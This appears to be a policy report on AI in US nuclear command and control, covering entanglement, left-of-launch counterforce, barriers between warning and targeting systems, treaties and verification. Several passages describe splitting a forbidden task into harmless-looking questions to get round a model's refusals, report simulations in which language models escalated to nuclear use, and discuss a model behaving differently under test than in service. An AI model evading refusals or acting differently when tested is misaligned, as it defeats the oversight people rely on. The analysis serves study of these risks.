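Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, has said more about the AI it wants than about the AI it has. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, according to Mishra and Reiner. In March 2025 STRATCOM's commander, General Cotton, told Congress that it needed data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), which implies that most of the adoption was still to come. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Correll, said the Pentagon was integrating AI, among other things, as it renewed its nuclear forces and NC3.

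The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) gives a fuller picture, based on a February 2025 workshop of 30 officials, academics and other specialists. More recently, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) found that nuclear uses of AI had become a lower priority at the Pentagon, although it was adding AI to the cybersecurity of NC3. The table separates what is in use from what is planned or only suspected.

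| Status | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **In use** | Rule-based programs that combine early-warning data; narrow tools for processing intercepted signals; the sensor-fusion tool Pathfinder | Federation of American Scientists; Mishra and Reiner |
| **Being added or explored** | Protection of networks against hacking; better ways to tell missiles from space debris and other clutter | Scharre and Depp; Hays |
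| **Stated aims** | Faster analysis of surveillance data; decision support; quicker sharing with allies | Saltini and colleagues |
| **Inferred by analysts** | AI in a new Navy data link; continuous re-ranking of nuclear targets | Saltini and colleagues |
| **Publicly unknown** | Any use of generative AI, such as large language models | Federation of American Scientists |

These inferences are uncertain. Saltini and colleagues think the Navy data link will probably include AI, but acknowledge that its developer, BAE Systems, does not explicitly mention AI. Participants at the workshop also said that much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, and that the government had no agreed method for deciding where to use AI.

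The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) describes AI integration as already under way. Two months later, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described existing early warning as semi-automated and further gains from AI as possible. Both accounts can be right if AI is entering through maintenance, cybersecurity and warning while targeting and launch decisions stay largely unchanged.

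The AI known to be in US nuclear command therefore mostly serves the retaliatory role. AI for finding targets is much more advanced in conventional forces, as Project Maven shows. Hays describes an Air Force network, the Advanced Battle Management System, that uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it. The Air Force has not formally made the network part of nuclear operations, but nuclear strike planners could still use the information it gathers on targets.

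### Entanglement

The physicist James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), examined what shared systems could do in a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia. American early-warning satellites detect conventional ballistic missiles as well as nuclear ones and help missile defences to intercept them. China would have a good military reason to disable those satellites, even if it had no intention of using nuclear weapons. Acton describes three ways in which this kind of attack could lead to nuclear war:

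- The United States might mistake the attack on its satellites for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- It might fear that it would soon lose the sensors it needed for damage limitation, and attack Chinese nuclear forces while it still could.
- One side might fear that the other was about to disarm it, and fire first.

Only a state that plans for damage limitation has to worry about losing the chance to carry it out. A state that planned to retaliate only against cities would still want its warning satellites, but an attack on them would give it no reason to rush into a counterforce strike.

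Weapons can be entangled too. China's DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres, can reach the American bases on Guam and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy DF-26 launchers to protect its bases and ships. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) calls the difficulty of telling what a weapon carries before it is fired "pre-launch ambiguity".

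Better image recognition does little to resolve this, because the launcher looks much the same with either warhead. Extra guards or special storage vehicles might provide a clue, but China could hide them or send them out with every unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 200 such launchers, 40 of them with nuclear warheads, and that American forces destroy 80 without knowing which ones are nuclear. On average, they would destroy 16 nuclear-armed launchers, two fifths of China's total, without ordering a nuclear counterforce strike. Chinese commanders would see their nuclear missiles being destroyed and would have to guess whether this was deliberate.

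U.S. B-52 bombers and some NATO fighter aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so their movements are also ambiguous to opponents.

AI can link systems that used to be separate. The FAS workshop warned that a model could spread from one entangled system to another because people found more uses for it, even if it never acted on its own. Shanahan adds that nobody knows all the connections. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a very large number of conventional networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

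Separate equipment would reduce the danger. China would have less reason to attack a satellite in a conventional war if it were used only for nuclear warning, and an attack on it would be easier to interpret. The United States has planned such a split in communications, with separate satellites due to take over the nuclear and battlefield work of its current AEHF system. But duplicate satellites are expensive, and separate data links can slow ordinary military operations. Much of the Pentagon's modernisation is meant to integrate systems instead. Saltini and colleagues describe a shipboard network that links communications, sensors and combat systems so that crews don't have to transfer target data by hand.

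### "Left of launch"

Missile defence planners often draw a missile's flight as a line from left to right. "Left of launch" operations try to stop the missile before it takes off, through hacking, sabotage or the bombing of its launcher. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defence. The Trump administration's 2019 missile defence review went further by treating interceptors, protective measures and attacks on missile forces as parts of the same defence.

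A left-of-launch attack is a counterforce operation even if its purpose is defensive, because a state has to find, identify and strike the launcher, as it would in a disarming strike. An interceptor is used only after a missile is in the air, but a left-of-launch attack has to come before there is any launch to detect. It therefore counts as counterforce whether the roles are separated by trigger or by target. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists made much the same objection to the 2019 Missile Defense Review, arguing that it described a first-strike capability.

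There is a reasonable case for such operations against a small arsenal. If North Korea were about to fire one missile at Seoul, destroying it on the ground could save many lives, and one bomb might replace several interceptors. Sabotage in peacetime might prevent the crisis altogether. The New Republic credits this approach with setting back North Korea's missile tests under Obama. But it is hard to tell a sabotaged missile from a badly made one, and North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017.

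Knowing that a launch is coming is the harder problem. Liquid-fuelled missiles may need fuelling before launch, which gives an observer some warning, but solid-fuelled missiles need much less preparation. When there are fewer preparations to see, an attacker has to rely more on predictions of what the other government will do.

Rhombus Power, an American company, sells AI to make such predictions. According to The New Republic, the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. Even a much higher score would be weak evidence that the software could predict a nuclear attack. A program that had predicted "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day since the end of the Second World War would have a perfect record but be useless as a warning. The magazine also cites a report that Rhombus tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed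 government client. This shows that the client is interested in the data, but not that it plans to attack because of a prediction.

Such software can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say it helped during fighting between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have looked like nuclear preparations, was something else. If that is right, close surveillance of nuclear bases gave a government a reason to hold back, but the same surveillance could help an attacker choose which bases to bomb.

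Correll warned in August 2026 that AI could speed up adversaries' targeting, leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. A Chinese or North Korean commander has the same reason to worry about American left-of-launch operations.

### Five ways to build a barrier

Engineers have several ways to keep a retaliatory system from becoming a counterforce one. Each makes some kinds of misuse harder but has a weakness that the system's owner can exploit.

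| Barrier | What it prevents | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate networks** | Automatic transfer of locations to strike planners, and the spread of faulty or hostile software | A copy carried across by hand, or a new connection |
| **Separate training data** | A warning model that also recognises launchers | Retraining with new examples |
| **Restricted tasks** | Outputs that only a strike planner needs | A software update that restores those outputs |
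| **Access controls** | Use by people without permission | Copies made earlier, or an order to grant permission |
| **Separate staff** | Casual sharing between warning officers and planners | Transfers, joint planning or an order to cooperate |

Workshop participants suggested air gaps, which disconnect a network from all others, to stop AI agents from spreading. An air gap is useful but isn't a complete barrier. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, demonstrated this around 2010 because it could travel on removable drives. A military network also needs maps, intelligence and software updates from outside, so people have to keep carrying data across the gap.

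Separate training data works best when the two roles depend on different kinds of information. A model trained on infrared images of missile exhaust has learned nothing useful about parked launchers, and a model that reroutes messages has learned only about networks. Separation works much less well for image recognition, because an engineer can adapt a program that recognises lorries by training it on pictures of launchers. The owner cannot simply forbid retraining, because narrow AI often needs it when its environment changes, as Mishra and Reiner explain. The updates that keep a system accurate could therefore also give it a new job.

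A restriction can limit what a system reports without disabling a whole feature. A warning system could report that 12 of 15 launchers had left their garrison but withhold where they had gone. This would alert a president to a crisis without giving planners coordinates. A system could also withhold locations for a day, after which they would be of little use against moving targets but would still help in counting an opponent's forces. However, the original images would still exist, and an update could remove either restriction.

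Access controls look stronger because nuclear forces already depend on them. Most American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, electronic locks that require a code before anyone can arm the weapon. Hays notes that the designers deliberately made these locks slow the process to leave time for human oversight. A similar lock on target data would have two weaknesses. First, data is much easier to copy than a warhead, so a planner who has seen a target list once may keep a copy. Second, the existing locks are meant to stop people from using a weapon without the president's permission, not to stop the president.

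Separate staff take longer to bypass than software controls, because people remember the rules and may object when someone breaks them. An officer who had spent years in early warning might ask why strike planners suddenly wanted the data. That could deter secret misuse, but an officer will normally obey a lawful order to share information.

An order from the top can defeat all five barriers at once, so each additional barrier adds less protection than it seems to. They are still worth having because they guard well against hackers, careless staff and a commander acting alone, and dismantling them takes time that a government might use to reconsider. But US policy would require the United States to open them, because it couldn't retaliate efficiently against the missiles an attacker had held back unless warning staff told strike planners which ones those were.

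### Why general-purpose models are harder to confine

A single-purpose classifier performs one task, such as detecting whether an image contains a launcher. To adapt it to a different task, engineers have to collect examples, retrain it and test it again. A user can switch a general-purpose language model to a new task by typing a new instruction. A model approved for summarising warning reports might therefore also be able to compare strike options without any change to its software.

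An AI model's owner can tell it to refuse a task, but a user can divide the forbidden task into harmless-looking questions about roads, vehicles and travel times. Participants at the FAS workshop heard that hackers could get round the protections on supposedly secure models almost instantly. Shanahan expects the problem to be worse with agents, because it's far harder to stop an advanced AI agent from doing what it must not do than to direct it towards a task.

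General models are also harder to test than classifiers. Engineers can give a classifier thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes, but they can't list every instruction a general model might receive. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, argues for approving models only for specific uses. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, he suggests that general models could coordinate the work while separately tested, single-purpose tools carry it out.

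That would make errors easier to find, but it could weaken separation. The coordinating model would have access to the warning tool, the mapping tool and perhaps the targeting tool, which would bring together information that had been kept apart. Restricting what the model can access would be safer. A language model with no current images and no link to a targeting database can discuss nuclear strategy, but it can't determine a launcher's current location.

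### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

General models are also hard to vouch for because their behaviour can change with the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

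On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. The chance of this was 5 to 15 per cent for nuclear-level actions, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

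At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactical nuclear use** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of strategic nuclear attack** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action that the accident rule then raised to all-out war. (Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, which contradicts the main text.) No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

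GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline, which is the most important result for confinement. In the nine games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. In the 12 games with one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three quarters of its games against the other two models. Someone who tested it only without a deadline could have approved it as a cautious adviser. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

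The high rate of nuclear use is much less informative because the rules rewarded it. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some instructions also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. The territorial score left out the dead civilians, frightened allies and possible disobedience that a real leader who used nuclear weapons would face. Payne did not compare the models with human players, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

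The simulations are even weaker evidence about systems in service. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He also says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. A military would be more likely to use one to summarise intelligence or suggest options to an officer, with different instructions from those in the games and people checking the results. The games didn't test how well a model would do that work, or whether it could help find a hidden launcher.

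## Promises, treaties and what an adversary can check

China can't send inspectors into US Strategic Command to check whether warning staff keep launcher locations from strike planners. It has to judge by what American leaders promise and what its own satellites and spies can see. No promise or treaty so far covers software that finds hidden missiles. The promises mostly concern who decides to launch a nuclear weapon, and the treaties limited objects big enough to photograph or count.

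### Who promised what

Official promises about AI and nuclear weapons are only a few years old. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the suggestion odd because they couldn't see why anyone would want to use AI that way. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review nevertheless promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

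France, Britain and the United States jointly made much the same promise that year, in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The word "informing" gives the promise a wide scope. Warning assessments and target lists both inform a president's decision, so a human has to take part in producing them. But the promise doesn't limit how good the software behind them can be.

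In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower statement. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House text in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, and China's official summary included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, then responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts was a win, though he wouldn't call it an agreement. Scharre and Depp also consider the statement a valuable first step.

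The following month, Congress included a related statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that positive human action is required to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but did not pass in that Congress.

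The most recent promise, and the least clear, is an understanding between Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. No written statement after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Bessent's version covers far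 more than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional war, but there is less evidence that China agreed to it.

Russia has made no comparable public commitment. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* reports that American, Chinese and Russian officials spent weeks before the summit discussing a joint commitment, but that Russia worried formal restrictions would limit its military freedom of action.

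### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command for the first time. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is not legally binding, but it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies saying that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

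The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

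Mennesson and Harjani (2026) summarise the different reasons the nuclear states gave in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. This fits McGuire's view that AI belongs throughout warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution missed dangers outside command systems, which is a fair description of its main gap.

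A separate resolution on military AI in general comes closer to counterforce. It led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) mentions targeting as one reason for the discussion. The United States had voted against that resolution too, fearing a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

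A state that opposes UN resolutions may still support human control. The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with* reports that India, which had abstained in 2025, endorsed the principle of human control at the United Nations in October 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to guarantee human control, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference.

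### A disarming strike with humans in control

Suppose an American president has software that tracks every Chinese launcher. The president studies its results, consults advisers for an hour and orders a disarming strike. People made every decision, so the president has kept the 2024 promise. The table applies four of the commitments to this and three other systems.

| System | 2022 joint promise | 2024 Biden–Xi statement | 2025 UN resolution | 2026 understanding, as Bessent described it |
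|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully automatic retaliation** | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| **Perimeter with a duty crew that can refuse** | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| **AI that assesses warnings for a president** | Allowed if people take part | Not covered | Allowed with human oversight | Probably allowed |
| **AI that tracks launchers for a disarming strike** | Allowed if people take part | Not covered | Allowed with oversight, or not covered if it belongs to a conventional network | Allowed if a person orders the strike |

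These commitments address the real danger that a machine could fire on a false alarm and start a war nobody wants. But they don't give China a reason to worry less about its launchers, because the only system that clearly violates them is automatic retaliation, which needn't help anyone find or destroy an opponent's weapons.

A promise of no first use comes much closer to separating the roles. It rules out a nuclear disarming strike, whether a person or an AI system would order it. China has made this promise, and India repeated its own at the United Nations in October and offered to make it legally binding. But the promise separates the roles by what would trigger a launch, so an opponent can't confirm the separation in advance. It also leaves a government free to attack nuclear forces with conventional missiles.

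### What the ABM Treaty and New START could count

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the role of missile defense by limiting the equipment for it. The United States and the Soviet Union could each defend two areas, reduced to one in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. If several hundred missiles survived a first strike, 100 interceptors could not shield the attacker from retaliation, whatever its leaders intended.

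Radars were harder to classify because the same large radar can warn of an attack or guide interceptors. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but it is exposed and poorly placed to manage a defence of the interior. Each side could check by satellite where a radar stood and which way it faced, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

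In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and later dismantled it. Verification detected the violation long before the radar was working, but the argument about its purpose lasted six years.

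The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which freed it to defend the whole country. By the end of 2017 it had deployed 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. A government can abandon a limit on hardware as easily as any other promise, but it then needs years to build the equipment, and its rivals can watch it do so.

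New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. They exchanged lists of their forces, notified each other of changes and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

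New START made a surprise build-up harder, but it did little to separate retaliation from counterforce because it capped the number of warheads without limiting what they could hit. While the treaty was in force, the Navy kept fitting the improved fuze to its submarine warheads, which greatly raised their chance of destroying a silo without adding to the warhead count.

The treaty did show that two countries could count hidden weapons without exposing them. Russia told the United States how many mobile launchers it kept at each base and let inspectors visit, but didn't have to report where launchers were while on patrol. A country with a few dozen launchers might find even this too revealing. China has long resisted nuclear arms talks and argues that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first.

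### Why software is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can often settle disagreements by taking measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart with a radiation detector, because their different warhead arrangements produced different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks produce their results, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

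Inspecting a warning program would be difficult even with better methods. Its owner would have to let a rival test it on pictures of launchers to prove that it can't recognise them, and the rival could learn from the results how to hide its own launchers. The program might also pass the test but behave differently in service. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply in games with deadlines, which is a reason not to trust tests done under one set of conditions. A dishonest owner could build in such a change deliberately.

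An inspector can record an approved program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to confirm that the program hasn't changed. However, the inspector can't use the hash to rule out a second program in another building.

Limits on warheads are much easier to verify than limits on targeting software. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 96 per cent chance within three. A country would have to break the limit many times for the cheating to matter militarily, and each violation gives inspectors another chance to detect it. But one hidden copy of a targeting program can serve a whole air force, and inspectors have no list of places to look for it.

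Negotiators could limit the equipment around the software, such as satellites, drones and data centres. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but a program that recognises lorries and launchers needs much less computing power than a leading language model and could run in an ordinary-looking office building.

### Five proposals for restraint

The proposals most relevant to counterforce try to get around this problem by limiting places, equipment or attacks.

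| Proposal | Kind of separation | What a rival could observe | A simple way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submarine sanctuaries** | By target, within an agreed area | Ships and patrol aircraft | Send in a quiet attack submarine |
| **Limits on tracking launchers** | By capability, if they limit equipment | The number and orbits of satellites | Buy images from private companies |
| **Limits on interceptors** | By capability | Launch sites, large radars and weapons in orbit | Upgrade shorter-range interceptors |
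| **Rules against attacking command systems** | By target | Physical attacks, but little of the hacking | Plant malicious software in peacetime |
| **Incident agreements and launch notices** | None directly | Almost every long-range missile test | Give no notice, or a false one |

A submarine sanctuary is an area where rivals agree not to hunt each other's missile submarines. The Soviet Union proposed such zones in the 1980s, but the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions during a conventional war and didn't want to give that up. Russia and China would still gain the most, because American, British and French submarines don't depend on bastions. A Chinese sanctuary in the South China Sea would cover waters that China's neighbours use and claim, so they would probably oppose it.

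Enforcement would also be awkward. A country that detected an intruder might keep quiet to avoid revealing how good its sensors were. If it did complain, the intruder's government could say that its submarine had been following an attack submarine.

Limits on tracking, such as a treaty cap on the number of radar satellites, would address AI-aided counterforce most directly. Halving the number of satellite passes over a launcher would double the average gap between passes and quadruple the area the launcher could reach in that time. But a government could still buy commercial images, and better software could extract more from its existing ones. The ABM Treaty and New START both protected surveillance satellites because governments needed them to check compliance, so a cap might make other treaties harder to verify. The United States also wants to track Chinese launchers that threaten its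 bases with conventional missiles. No nuclear-armed government has made such a cap a public priority.

Limits on interceptors have a better record and much clearer supporters. Russia and China have long wanted to constrain American missile defence. The Trump administration is instead planning Golden Dome, a defence of the whole country that includes interceptors in space. InoSMI's *Атака на одного — атака на всех* (2026), a Russian translation of a South China Morning Post article, warns that the project could deepen mistrust just as Trump seeks disarmament talks with Putin and Xi. American supporters of missile defence reply that a strict limit would leave the United States open to a North Korean attack.

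A limit on US missile interceptors might reassure Russia without reassuring North Korea. Suppose the United States has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile. If 500 Russian missiles survive a first strike, the interceptors will stop about 80 and about 420 will get through. If ten North Korean missiles survive, the United States can fire ten interceptors at each and will almost certainly stop them all, assuming that decoys don't draw the interceptors away and that their failures are independent. Negotiators might therefore agree on a cap that preserves Russia's and perhaps China's ability to retaliate while leaving the United States a defence against North Korea. North Korea would still have reason to fire early, because the cap would not preserve its ability to retaliate.

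Before the Shenzhen summit, officials considered banning AI-enabled cyberattacks that disrupt nuclear command and communications, according to 최 in *미중러, 선전 APEC서 핵무기 AI 통제 논의, 3국 정상회담 의제 조율*, a Korean article that relays the South China Morning Post. Such a ban would go further than the human-control pledges because it would forbid one route to a disarming strike. Neither Bessent's account of the summit nor Xinhua's mentions it.

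Limiting the ban to cyberattacks that use AI would make it harder to enforce, since a victim may be unable to tell whether AI helped write the malicious code. A ban on all cyberattacks would be clearer, but a program that is only stealing information can look much like one waiting to shut the network down, and no major power is likely to give up spying. Physical attacks are easier to see. James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed in 2021 that countries keep their spacecraft out of agreed zones around one another's high-altitude satellites. The satellite's owner could then observe an approach before any damage occurred. The rule would work best for satellites used only for nuclear missions, which a rival has less reason to attack in a conventional war.

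Incident agreements and other confidence-building measures require much less. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The November talks covered launch notices for all three countries, after China tested a submarine missile in July 2026 without giving the usual warning. 최 reports that Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the talks were most likely to produce a result in this area. Warning satellites would detect most violations within minutes. Launch notices make a country less likely to mistake a test for an attack, though they don't stop anyone from building better counterforce weapons.

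Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. They see confidence-building measures as a possible place to start. For instance, governments could tell each other about serious AI errors in warning systems. Each government would have to trust the others' reports, and would probably leave out of its own anything that revealed a weakness.

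### Can promises help if nobody can check them?

The best evidence for unverified promises comes from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps a few days later. Without a treaty or inspections, the two countries removed thousands of weapons from service. American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, but waiting for a verified treaty would probably have left many of those weapons in the field as the Soviet Union fell apart.

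Mennesson and Harjani make a similar case for the UN resolution. They argue that it gives governments a common standard for later talks, and that nuclear states would have had little reason to resist a non-binding text if they expected it to have no influence. Their explanation is plausible, though the states may simply have disliked the text.

A promise can also change what happens inside a government. An officer who receives a proposal for automatic launch can point to the published policy, and Congress can ask why the Pentagon wants money for something the president has ruled out. McGuire's story suggests that this matters. In 2021 the Pentagon didn't take the danger seriously enough to argue about the sentence, which is now an obstacle for anyone who wants to automate a launch. A rule against giving launcher locations to strike planners could work the same way, although it would conflict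 with current US policy on retaliation.

One example of the problem with such promises is the 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Clinton then told American audiences many times that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. Nobody could verify this, and Russian crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement may have reduced the danger from an accidental launch, but Clinton spoke as though it had removed the threat.

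Human-control pledges could create the same false confidence. A politician who hears that the United States and China have agreed to keep AI away from nuclear weapons may think the agreement also removes the danger to hidden forces. The pledges don't define control. An officer who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is technically in the loop, but may have no way to question it.

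These examples suggest judging a promise by what a government would have to do to break it. Returning thousands of short-range weapons to bases and ships takes months and leaves signs that others can see. Changing a missile's target or giving a strike planner access to a database is faster and leaves no such signs. A promise about software is still useful as an order to one's own officials, but a rival would be unwise to leave its launchers in garrison because of it.

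### Hiding better or asking for restraint

A government worried about its launchers can either ask its rival to stop looking for them or make them harder to find. In the earlier example of 20 launchers, decoys that cut the attacker's chance of destroying each one from 99 to 95 per cent would cut its chance of destroying them all from 82 to 36 per cent.

An agreement to limit tracking could have the same effect if the rival kept it. If the defender thinks there is a one in four chance that the rival is cheating, it has to put the attacker's chance of complete success at about 47 per cent. The defender can't be certain about its decoys either, but it can change them quickly without anyone's consent, and they work against countries that never signed the agreement.

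Hiding has drawbacks that a successful agreement would avoid. A poor country may not be able to afford quiet submarines or realistic decoys, and launchers that leave their garrisons in a crisis can look as if they are preparing to fire. Hiding also makes arms control harder. Inspectors counting launchers need much of the same information as analysts trying to find them, so a country that hides its force too well can't easily prove that it has kept to a limit. New START offered a reasonable compromise by letting inspectors count launchers at their bases without tracking them on patrol.

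Hiding is still the safer choice for launchers and submarines, and an agreement is most useful when it protects a country's ability to hide them. Warning satellites are hard to hide because they follow predictable orbits that other countries can track, and large radars and known command bunkers can't move. Spare satellites and mobile command posts would help, but they are expensive and take years to build. Until they are ready, a country depends partly on its rival's decision not to attack the existing systems.
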